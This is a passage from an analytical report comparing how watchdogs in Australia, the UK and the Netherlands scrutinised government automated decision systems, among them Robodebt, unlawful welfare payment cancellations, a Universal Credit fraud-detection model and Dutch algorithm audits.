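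Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman's office later received a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 advice was incorrect and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The document came with an explanation that officials had changed the proposal since 2014 and so no longer needed new legislation. The 2014 instructions to the lawyers would have shown that this was false, but officials deliberately withheld them.

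The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated separately and found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It made no finding of corruption against a colleague whom the Royal Commission had also criticised for misleading the Ombudsman.

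In his report, Glenn thanked the Department of Human Services for its "cooperation and assistance". His office had asked both departments for documents but never used its power to compel their release. Without a formal demand, there is no penalty for withholding documents. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*, the Royal Commission thought the office had assumed public servants would follow their code of conduct.

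### How the Royal Commission judged the Ombudsman

Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure, because Glenn already had doubts. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), he told the Royal Commission that he should have referred the department to a tribunal over the scheme's lawfulness. A draft of his report had raised the legal question, but the final version did not.

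The Royal Commission concluded that Glenn could have kept the draft passage in the report without settling the question. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission found that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and a shield against critics. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises the 2017 report as finding that the system complied with the law, although the Royal Commission criticised the report for not commenting on that. If a watchdog leaves out a question without saying so, readers can easily assume that it found nothing wrong.

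The office returned to the scheme in April 2019, when a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations and made four more (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). On 23 September, Manthorpe told Parliament that his office was still receiving complaints and monitoring the scheme (Manthorpe, 2019, *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*). In the same month the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the scheme stopped soon afterwards. The office's follow-up had checked whether the department carried out the recommendations, none of which dealt with legality.

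The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that Parliament strengthen the Ombudsman's powers. The resulting bill required agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. It also let investigators search an agency's computer records remotely, so they would not have to rely on officials to find and hand over documents. Iain Anderson, the current Ombudsman, told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that his office, not the agency, must decide which records are relevant. Civil Liberties Australia called the changes piecemeal because the Ombudsman would still have no power to decide complaints. By March 2026 the government had implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

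### Demerits and penalties for job seekers

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is in charge of the TCF. Contracted private employment firms, called providers, set most job seekers' tasks and record their failures. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, decides financial penalties. Under the TCF, job seekers move between three zones.

| Zone | How a job seeker enters it | What can happen there | How to return to the Green Zone |
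|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Starts here | A failure without a valid reason brings a demerit | Already there |
| Warning | First demerit | Interview with the provider at three demerits; Services Australia assesses the person at five | Meet every requirement for six months, or be assessed as unable to meet them |
| Penalty | Assessed as able to meet the requirements after five demerits | Loss of one week's payment, then two weeks', then cancellation | Meet every requirement for three months |

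Cancellation therefore usually comes at the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. The person loses at least four weeks of payments (about $1,430 at the lowest JobSeeker rate in 2025) and has to apply again.

Before April 2022, at a person's third failure in the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia official had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the official recorded the failure and the software automatically cancelled the payment, because under the law the official "must" reduce or cancel it.

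The 2022 amendment replaced "must" with "may", so an official could spare someone who, for example, had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The software had no step for this choice, and officials did not consider it themselves before recording the failure. A human took part in every case, so merely requiring human involvement would not have prevented the fault.

### Why nobody changed the software

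DEWR said it had never intended the amendment to change anything. It told the Ombudsman that the new wording was meant to better reflect existing practice, and the official memorandum accompanying the bill said that processes would stay the same. However, the memorandum also said that officials could decide not to cancel a payment when cancellation was "not the appropriate response", which they could not do if the software cancelled the payment first.

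*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* traces the mistake to a misunderstanding inside DEWR. The policy team assumed the lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the amendment would mean and gave no advice on its effect on automation.

Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021, a year before the law changed, its staff asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss the bill. The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then repeated by email that existing processes would continue. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached its view.

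### From the first warning to the published report

DEWR learned of the problem by chance in September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The discretion becomes law and the software stays the same |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers warn DEWR |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice on the problem |
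| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
| 4 December 2024 | The Secretary notifies the Ombudsman |
| 4 February 2025 | The Ombudsman announces an investigation |
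| August 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes the first report |

The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause, under a different section of the law, which covers people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The Secretary paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024.

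The time to finding was three years and four months, including almost two years after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman accepted that DEWR's position was uncertain in September 2023, but thought the draft advice in March 2024 gave it enough reason to act. By waiting until July, DEWR left job seekers to bear the consequences if the advice turned out to be right. The Ombudsman also said DEWR should have told his office in July, rather than five months later.

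### Safeguards that failed or never existed

Both agencies had quality checks, but none found the error. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its own business rules, which still required cancellation, so software that cancelled payments passed. Services Australia checked whether officials' decisions had support in legislation, but its staff assumed the automatic step was lawful.

DEWR's checks could find faults that stopped the software from working as its designers intended. In February 2024, they revealed that an earlier software repair had caused 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. The unlawful cancellations, however, occurred because the software still worked as intended after the law had changed.

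The Ombudsman's guide for agencies recommends testing an automated system against the legislation when it is built and whenever it is modified. Retesting after modifications would not have caught this fault because nobody modified the software. The guide also recommends monitoring a system throughout its life, which could have caught the fault if it included checking the system against the statute again. A change in the law needs to prompt a test even if the code stays the same.

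Parliament's 2022 amendments also required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering fairness, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility in online employment services. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023, but postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission, an inquiry into harmful automation, so that it would fit a planned government-wide policy on automated decisions. The law set no deadline, but the Ombudsman found that a delay of over three years did not satisfy it, and that DEWR could have made a framework and revised it later.

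The August 2025 report made seven recommendations:

1. DEWR should not resume the cancellations until it has corrected the errors and can ensure that decisions are lawful.
2. The Secretary should establish the Digital Protections Framework.
3. Both agencies should give staff a short guide to who does what when they draft legislation, including who checks automated systems.
4. Staff who make these decisions or write policy about them should have yearly training in administrative law.
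5. Both agencies should continually check that the TCF complies with the law.
6. They should plan how to find errors, measure the harm and put it right, including for large groups at once.
7. They should fix harmful automation problems quickly and tell the Ombudsman promptly.

The agencies accepted the recommendations that applied to them. DEWR had also commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to examine the software. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound and found that the software's logic did not match the policy or the law. Deloitte later had to correct some footnotes and references in its report, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

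### Whether the remedy was fair

Four months later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined the same cancellations again and counted 985 unlawful decisions about the 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

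DEWR had decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. It first checked existing records, then invited the remaining people to send more information. By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. DEWR argued that the compensation scheme required it to assess each person's actual loss. Some of the people affected might have lost their payments lawfully.

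The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had made the error, but people had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier to challenge a refusal or claim further losses. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the unlawful cancellation, and the letter confirming compensation did not include the amount. The Ombudsman's argument is persuasive because the evidence had become harder to find over time, and DEWR was responsible for much of the delay.

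The investigation also looked at the decisions that put people at risk of cancellation. Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers with providers between July and September 2024 and found that 51% could not meet the requirements in their job plans. Often the reason was something new that they disclosed. Services Australia overturned 27% of the 18,170 failures it investigated in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of four of these investigations. In one, the official imposed a penalty without telling the job seeker about the right to a review.

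These figures suggest that a lawful final step alone would not have made the system fair, because some people should never have reached it. The December report made eight more recommendations, including better records from providers and closer supervision of their decisions. DEWR accepted those that applied to it.

### Compensation and repairs in 2026

The 964 people were a small part of the problem. In March 2025 DEWR paused more penalties after finding failures that affected over 10,000 people, according to the welfare lobby group ACOSS. The software had also been cancelling payments about two days too early when people did not reconnect with employment services, because it counted the four weeks from the day they were told about their failure instead of the day they were told to reconnect. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre,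 2026) reports that more than 80,000 payments a year were being cancelled under these rules before the pause. The number of people affected may be lower, if some had payments cancelled more than once.

DEWR has pointed out that a large majority of people who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later, so many may have lost nothing. But some could still have needed the payment before they found work.

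In October 2026 DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation for these cancellations and for others connected with refusing or leaving work. Under DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, and extra losses of up to $250 also need little evidence. This meets part of the Ombudsman's criticism, but people still have to apply. He had wanted agencies to take account of stress and trauma, but the scheme pays for stress or anxiety only if it is connected with a personal injury that qualifies for compensation.

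Two parts of the TCF resumed on 26 October 2026: cancellation for failing to reconnect within four weeks, and suspension of payments for refusing work. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful in August 2025 remain paused. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR Secretary Simon Duggan said he expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027 with more human involvement. He said that DEWR and Services Australia had agreed on a protocol for drafting legislation and were testing the processes that can affect payments.

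When cancellations resumed, the Digital Protections Framework was still a draft, four and a half years after Parliament had required it. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that public consultation took place in September 2026. Welfare organisations on DEWR's advisory group for the TCF objected to the restart and said DEWR had not answered their questions. The Ombudsman's recommendation had left the Secretary to judge when the system was ready, so the department that missed the fault also decided when it was fixed.

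### What the Ombudsman did differently

In 2025 the office addressed legality in its first finding and formally declared the agencies' conduct contrary to law. It was also less willing to accept officials' assurances. When DEWR described its consultation on the amendment but supplied no evidence of it, the office noted the lack of evidence in its report and was not reassured by the description. Staff read the emails between the two agencies and found the unanswered question about "must". During the second investigation, DEWR asked the office to comment on its compensation plans. The office did so but declined to endorse the plans, and later found them unfair.

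The office also faced much easier circumstances than in 2017. DEWR had taken legal advice, stopped the cancellations and admitted the problem before the investigation started. The Robodebt departments had insisted that their scheme was lawful and had hidden evidence that it might not be. The TCF case therefore does not show how the office would handle a department that denied a serious legal fault.

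Complaints were less useful as a warning in the TCF case than in Robodebt. People who received a Robodebt letter could often tell that the debt was wrong because they knew when they had worked, but job seekers whose payments stopped could not tell that an official had skipped a legal step. Services Australia's standard letter told them only that they had no reasonable excuse.

The Ombudsman's office also depended on DEWR for the number of people affected, and on a consultancy that DEWR had hired to examine the software. The new power to search records remotely could reduce this dependence, but investigators still need a reason to look. DEWR held the lawyers' warning for 14 months before it briefed the office, and nothing in the job seekers' letters would have led anyone to ask for it.

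## A benefit fraud model under yearly audit in the United Kingdom

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened its Australian investigations after complaints or a warning from the department. In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) audits the Department for Work and Pensions every year, whether or not anyone complains. Its reports cover one machine learning model from its trial onwards. The model flags potentially fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances. Robodebt applied rules that officials wrote down, but this model was trained on past cases, so a lawyer could not compare it with a statute to find out whether it treats people unfairly.

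### How the model works

People who have just claimed Universal Credit can ask for an advance, which they repay later, to cover their bills until their first regular payment. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

The National Audit Office's work helped bring about the model. In March 2020 it reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had identified 97,780 suspected cases of fraud involving benefit advances by the end of 2019. At £1,000 to £1,500 per case, these were worth £98 million to £147 million. The department quoted these figures in its data protection assessment of the model. The department tested the model in 2021–22 and has used it regularly since May 2022. Together with other automated checks, the model replaced a rule that every claimant attend an appointment before receiving an advance.

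The model is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into groups. The department trained it on data from old claims and past fraud referrals. Each new request then goes through four steps:

1. The model gives the request a score, which is its estimate of the probability of fraud.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker.
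3. The caseworker reviews the evidence and approves or rejects the request.
4. The result goes back into the data that the department uses to improve the model.

Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model chose the case. They also receive some requests from a control group, so they cannot assume that everyone they review is a likely fraudster. A rejected applicant can apply again, and the rejection does not end their main Universal Credit claim.

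The model depends on past referrals, which is a weakness. If staff used to be more suspicious of one group, the model could learn to flag that group more often. Caseworkers would then review more people from that group and find more fraud among them, which could reinforce the pattern.

### From the first warning to the refusal to publish

The public learned about the model in July 2022 from the department's accounts and the NAO's report on them. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the British legal charity Public Law Project, calls this disclosure the first confirmation that the department was using machine learning to detect fraud.

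A year later, the National Audit Office warned of an "inherent risk" that such algorithms unfairly select vulnerable people or people with certain protected characteristics, the traits on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination. Before launch, the department had tested its fraud models for uneven effects by age, gender and pregnancy. The results were largely inconclusive, but some models showed bias towards selecting older claimants. The time to finding was therefore about 14 months from the start of regular use.

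The department attributed part of the age gap to fraudsters being more likely to claim to be over 25, because people over 25 can receive more money. It told the auditors that it repeated the tests every week and had found no further significant gaps. The auditors described its controls as tight but did not publish the size of any gap.

Six days after the accounts came out, someone made a freedom of information request to the National Audit Office (NAO) for the documents behind its account of the model, including the evidence of bias. The NAO refused in its reply, *DWP use of AI to prevent fraud* (2023), because the department had supplied the information in confidence. The NAO also feared that departments would hand over as little as possible in future if it released such material, and added that audited bodies "regularly challenge" how far its access rights extend. Confidentiality helped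 the auditors see the evidence, but it also meant that everyone else had to rely on their summary.

At a hearing on the accounts, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee asked whether historical data could make the results biased. Neil Couling, a senior official, shared the concern and replied, "I do not want to preside over a system that does that", according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. He said a human always made the decision.

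The Public Accounts Committee concluded in *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23* (December 2023) that the department had not done enough to understand how machine learning affected claimants. The department had also not told the public how many requests an algorithm had reviewed. The committee recommended that the department consider in its next annual report whether these tools delayed or reduced legitimate claims, how many people this affected, and whether they came from specific groups.

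In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that it would publish the results of its bias assessments that summer. Its annual report then described its method and gave a reassuring conclusion, but left out the results. In July 2024 the National Audit Office reported in a single paragraph that the department had withheld the results "to conceal from fraudsters how its model operates" and that the department saw no cause for concern, given its safeguards. The auditors did not object or give their own assessment of the results, and they made no new recommendations that year.

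### How the results came out

The Public Law Project obtained the department's 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department's reassurance could still have been true, because a statistically significant gap can be small, but the annual report gave readers no way to judge whether it was.

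In January 2025 the committee said it remained concerned and asked the department to share the results. The department insisted there was nothing to worry about, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. It briefed the committee privately in June and published a new assessment on 17 July, covering the year to March 2025. The next day its most senior official, the permanent secretary, wrote to the committee about the publication.

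This probably came about mainly because the committee kept returning to the subject after each set of accounts. But the committee depended on others for its material. It based its hearings on the NAO's reports and also drew on evidence from Public Law Project, as the charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* describes.

### Referral gaps and outcome gaps

The Department for Work and Pensions' July assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups of claimants on two measures. The referral gap is how much more often the model flags requests from one group than from another. The outcome gap is how much more often caseworkers reject one group's flagged requests than another's.

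Suppose two age groups, 35 to 44 and 55 to 65, each make 100,000 requests. The numbers below are invented, but they produce the same two ratios as the department's figures for these groups.

| | Aged 35–44 | Aged 55–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Rejected by a caseworker | 200 | 325 |
| Approved after review | 800 | 2,475 |
| Share of flagged requests rejected | 20% | 11.6% |

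The referral gap is 2,800 divided by 1,000, or 2.8. That gap alone might only mean that more of the requests from the older group are fraudulent. But the outcome gap is 11.6% divided by 20%, or 0.58, so the model is also wrong more often when it flags an older person. As a result, about three times as many people in the older group have to be checked before receiving money the department agrees to pay.

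The department published these ratios for 2024–25. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups fared the same.

| Group | Compared with | Referral gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
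| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks. Most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit.

The department counts a result as good if both ratios are on the same side of 1. The result for couples passes this test because the model flags them less often and caseworkers also reject fewer of their flagged requests. But the flags on couples were right only about a quarter as often as the flags on single people. With the same invented starting numbers, 790 couples and 800 single claimants would be checked and then receive their money, but the checks would catch only 40 couples compared with 200 single claimants. The department's test misses this difference because it is based only on the direction of each gap,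 not its size.

The figures for nationality are harder to interpret. Caseworkers rejected flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals at almost the same rate. This could happen if fraud were more common in requests that gave a non-UK nationality, perhaps because fraudsters had lied about their circumstances. It could also happen if the model were missing fraud among UK nationals. To tell which, an examiner would need to know how much fraud there was in each group's unflagged requests. The department already sends caseworkers a random sample of low-risk requests, which could help, but its assessment doesn't break that sample down by nationality.

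Whichever explanation is right, non-UK nationals with legitimate requests face more checks. The outcome figures also depend on caseworkers' judgement, because the department treats a rejected request as confirmed fraud. If caseworkers are harsher towards one group, the model will look more accurate for that group than it is.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It also admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups and promised to retrain it. Flagged requests that caseworkers approved were delayed by a median of one day.

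### Why the department tested only one protected characteristic

The Equality Act protects nine characteristics, including age, race, sex, disability, religion and marriage. The 2025 assessment covers only age, which the department can work out from the date of birth on every claim.

For the others it relies on an optional questionnaire. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say", because those who answer may differ from those who don't. Too few of the people whom the model flagged had done so. The department therefore also looked at nationality, reported illness and whether the claim came from a couple, none of which it counts as protected. (The Act's definition of race does include nationality.)

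In 2023 the department told the auditors that it was working on tests across more protected characteristics. It also planned to combine personal data that it kept on separate computer platforms for security reasons. Two years later it reported on one protected characteristic, down from the three it had tested before launch.

Amnesty International told the committee that the department "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department has a reasonable statistical argument for rejecting patchy data, but that doesn't show that the model is fair. The department could survey a random sample of claimants and follow up with those who don't reply, which would cost less than collecting the information from everyone.

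### Secrecy and fraudsters

The department's argument for secrecy has some merit. Its published ratios show that the model is much less likely to flag people who report an illness than others, and a fraudster could use that information. Officials elsewhere in government also told the NAO that they sometimes found it difficult to be transparent without helping people evade their checks.

Critics answer that nobody outside the department can properly scrutinise a system it keeps secret. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks from the public. The department also weakened its case for secrecy in 2025, when it published the kind of results it had called too risky to publish in 2024 and kept using the model.

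Some of what remains secret would be of little use to a fraudster. In December 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions published *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record of the model, under a government transparency scheme. The department withheld 17 entries, including the model's name and how often it is used. Two years earlier, the committee had complained that the public did not know how many requests an algorithm had reviewed. Big Brother Watch had to get the figure, almost a million a year, from internal documents.

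Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can appeal when a department refuses a freedom of information request, but cannot appeal when it withholds part of a transparency record. There is a good case for hiding the model's exact inputs and threshold, but a much weaker one for hiding its error rates, which people need to judge whether the model is fair.

### What the October 2025 study added

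The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) contains the auditors' fullest account of the model. They stated more plainly than the department that it was "over-referring" people aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals, though the ratios were the department's own. The report came almost three and a half years after regular use of the model began. The auditors also pointed out that people have to find and supply extra evidence, a burden that the one-day delay does not capture.

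The study also reported that the model had saved an estimated £4.4 million in three years. The department could not say how much the model had cost, because it did not separate that spending from its other work on data analytics. In a letter that Trendall quotes, the permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, wrote that about 7,000 people had their requests rejected after the model flagged them. That is roughly 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25.

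The department estimates that fraud and error in advances were between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, and it credits the model with helping to more than halve the problem. But Schofield put the range for 2021–22 at £20 million to £85 million, already well below the NAO's earlier figures. The department began using the model regularly only after that year. He attributed much larger savings to the department's other controls.

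The department's best evidence for the model is that caseworkers found fraud in flagged requests 2.9 times as often as in a random control sample. This improves on random checks, but most flagged people may still be innocent. Even £60 million would be 7.5% of the money advanced. If about 7.5% of requests in the control sample were fraudulent, about 22% of flagged requests would be too. This estimate is rough because the official figure leaves out fraud that the department stopped before paying.

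### Whether a yearly audit means yearly attention

The NAO reported on the department's accounts every summer, but its coverage of the model varied widely.

| NAO report | What it contained about the model |
|---|---|
| Accounts, July 2022 | Confirmation of the trial |
| Accounts, July 2023 | Description, warning about bias and early test results |
| Accounts, July 2024 | One paragraph, including the decision not to publish |
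| Accounts, July 2025 | Nothing |
| Separate study, October 2025 | Savings, effects on different groups and limits of the tests |
| Accounts, July 2026 | Nothing |

The gap in July 2025 did little harm, because the National Audit Office announced in that report that it was preparing the separate study. There was more to follow up in July 2026, because the department had promised a year earlier to retrain the model and measure the gaps again. But the National Audit Office did not mention machine learning that time, so it did not report whether the retraining had worked.

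In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether money went where Parliament intended, which helps explain the omission. The auditor has treated fraud and error above 1% of benefit spending as serious enough to qualify the accounts. In 2024–25, 1% of spending on benefits other than the State Pension was about £1.5 billion, almost twice the value of all the advances that year. Unfair flagging may not appear in the accounts, because a person who waits an extra day and then receives the right amount creates no error in spending. The October 2025 report was a value-for-money study, which the auditor chose to carry out and has no duty to repeat.

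The 2026 report describes work that could lead the auditors to return to the model. They are holding workshops with officials on the controls that protect Universal Credit from fraud and error. But they want to decide how much fraud and error to tolerate in the accounts, perhaps with a threshold above 1%, rather than to assess fairness to claimants.

The committee also turned to concerns other than the model. The Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2026) was published in February. According to the NAO's summary, it said the department should take mistakes by its own officials as seriously as claimants' errors and fraud. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026), sent in May, the chair asked for more assurance about the department's target for overpayments, official error and data-sharing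 with the education department.

The committee kept some pressure on the department through letters, which also made Schofield's figures on savings public. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, cited the case as an example of why departments must be open about machine learning. On 10 July 2026, the day after the auditor signed the report on the accounts, the permanent secretary wrote to the committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The committee published the letter in September (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026).

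Meanwhile, another standing watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), had examined the model. The IMA checks how British public bodies treat the rights that EU citizens kept after Brexit. Its staff visited the department and saw classified information. In August, the IMA published *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), closing the case with no further action, partly because nationality "is not a risk factor in the model".

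That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because other details of a claim may be linked to nationality, and the department's figures showed that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Those figures do not separate EU citizens from other foreign nationals, so they don't prove the IMA wrong. The IMA also drew on assurances from other organisations, including an NAO report on the department's accounts. The NAO had based its 2023 description of the model's safeguards on the department's own governance documents.

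## Dutch government algorithms checked against one audit standard

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer in its Dutch-language reports) has used one set of questions to audit many different algorithms, whereas Britain's National Audit Office returned to the same fraud model several times.

### One framework for every algorithm

In its first audit of algorithms, the Court asked all ministries which ones they used to make predictions or guide decisions. The ministries listed dozens, most of them simple programs that sent out letters or did a first sorting of benefit applications. No more than 10% were technically sophisticated. Officials had separate rules on privacy, data security and IT management, but no common standard for judging an algorithm as a whole. The Court wrote one with experts from inside and outside government and published it in January 2021.

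The framework looks at an algorithm from five perspectives. The table gives a typical question from each, in simplified form.

| Perspective | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the organisation put its agreements with outside suppliers in writing? |
| Model and data | Does anyone compare the inputs with the outputs, to make sure no one's case has disappeared? |
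| Privacy | Does the organisation collect only the personal data it needs? |
| IT general controls | Can only authorised staff change the code? |
| Ethics | Can a person check the algorithm's decisions? |

Auditors do not score ethics separately. They attach its principles, such as fairness and human control, to the risks in the other four areas.

The Court tested the framework on three algorithms. One sorted applications from the public by whether they needed a light or a thorough check. Another helped inspectors find objects that fell short of legal standards. The third compared a camera image with a passport photograph to decide whether to let someone into a building. After reading documents and interviewing officials, the Court concluded that these algorithms "were not black boxes", because it could analyse how they worked. None was self-learning, which made them easier to explain.

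These algorithms were still difficult to audit. In two of the three cases, officials could produce little or no evidence of their IT controls, partly because they assumed an outside service provider had taken care of them. In another case, the organisation did not store the input data because it had to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check the data after the algorithm had run and could not have repeated the calculation.

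### Three passes and six failures

The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations and published the results in May 2022. According to the full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that they thought most likely to be used badly. They covered different policy fields and types of technology, and left out trials and algorithms no longer in use. Because they chose risky cases, the results do not show what share of all government algorithms would fail.

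An algorithm passed only if the organisation had taken measures against all the main risks. One high remaining risk was enough to fail it.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments to check | Passed |
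| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses businesses' applications for COVID-19 support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for the state pension | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
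| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several counts |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The collection agency, which used one of them, had a written agreement with the vehicle registry about the quality of its service and regularly monitored performance and disruptions.

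The failures on IT controls matter because someone who gains access to an algorithm could change decisions about large numbers of people. The system that contains the housing benefit rules calculates €15.8 billion a year in various benefits for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The benefits department could not show clearly enough that only the right staff had access to the data and the algorithm.

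The National Office for Identity Data outsourced the development and management of its photograph checker to a supplier. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office could not check whether the software still did its job. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) warns in an English summary of the audit that this could lead to discrimination. The three algorithms in the 2021 trial were open to analysis, but the contract made this one a black box, regardless of its technology.

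The police failed the audit partly because they did not check their Criminality Anticipation System for bias. The system forecasts where and when incidents are likely, much as PredPol did in Los Angeles. It learns from data, so past policing could skew its forecasts, just as past referrals could skew the British fraud model. The police also had not assessed the system's effects on privacy, and had collected nationality data that its calculations did not use.

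The Court found that most of the nine organisations did not test for bias, so it could not rule out that some algorithms treated certain groups unfairly. It did not establish that the police system was biased.

The rule that an algorithm had to be in use also led the Court to drop a notorious risk model it had originally selected. The benefits department had used the model from April 2013 to July 2020 to choose applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. The Court pointed out that switching the model off also had a drawback, because the department needed more staff to check applications without it.

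### Promises of repair

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. According to the Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), she replied to the Netherlands Court of Audit because she coordinated digital policy across government. But the police and the migration directorate came under another ministry, and the Court called their response "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with her intentions. It wanted the responsible minister to ask both organisations to address the risks.

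She later told the Tweede Kamer that she was preparing government-wide guidance on using algorithms, based partly on the Court's framework. This brought the Court's questions to organisations it had not audited. But guidance does not fix individual algorithms. The owner of the photograph checker, for example, still needed a better contract or another way to test it.

### The 2024 survey of AI systems

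The Court next asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using and any they had tried out in the past five years. All of them answered. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) counts 433 systems: 120 in use, 167 on trial, 141 that had ended and 5 whose status was unknown. The police were using the most, with 23.

For 54% of the systems, there was no demonstrable risk assessment. Organisations had made none for 28%, and it was unknown whether they had made one for another 26%. The English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the finding when it reports that organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems. But an organisation that cannot say whether it assessed a system is unlikely to be managing the risks well. Organisations also did not know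 whether 35% of the systems in use were meeting expectations.

Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, appeared in the government's public algorithm register. The share is low partly because the total includes trials and discontinued systems, and organisations did not have to register everything. But even if all 22 were in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the systems in use.

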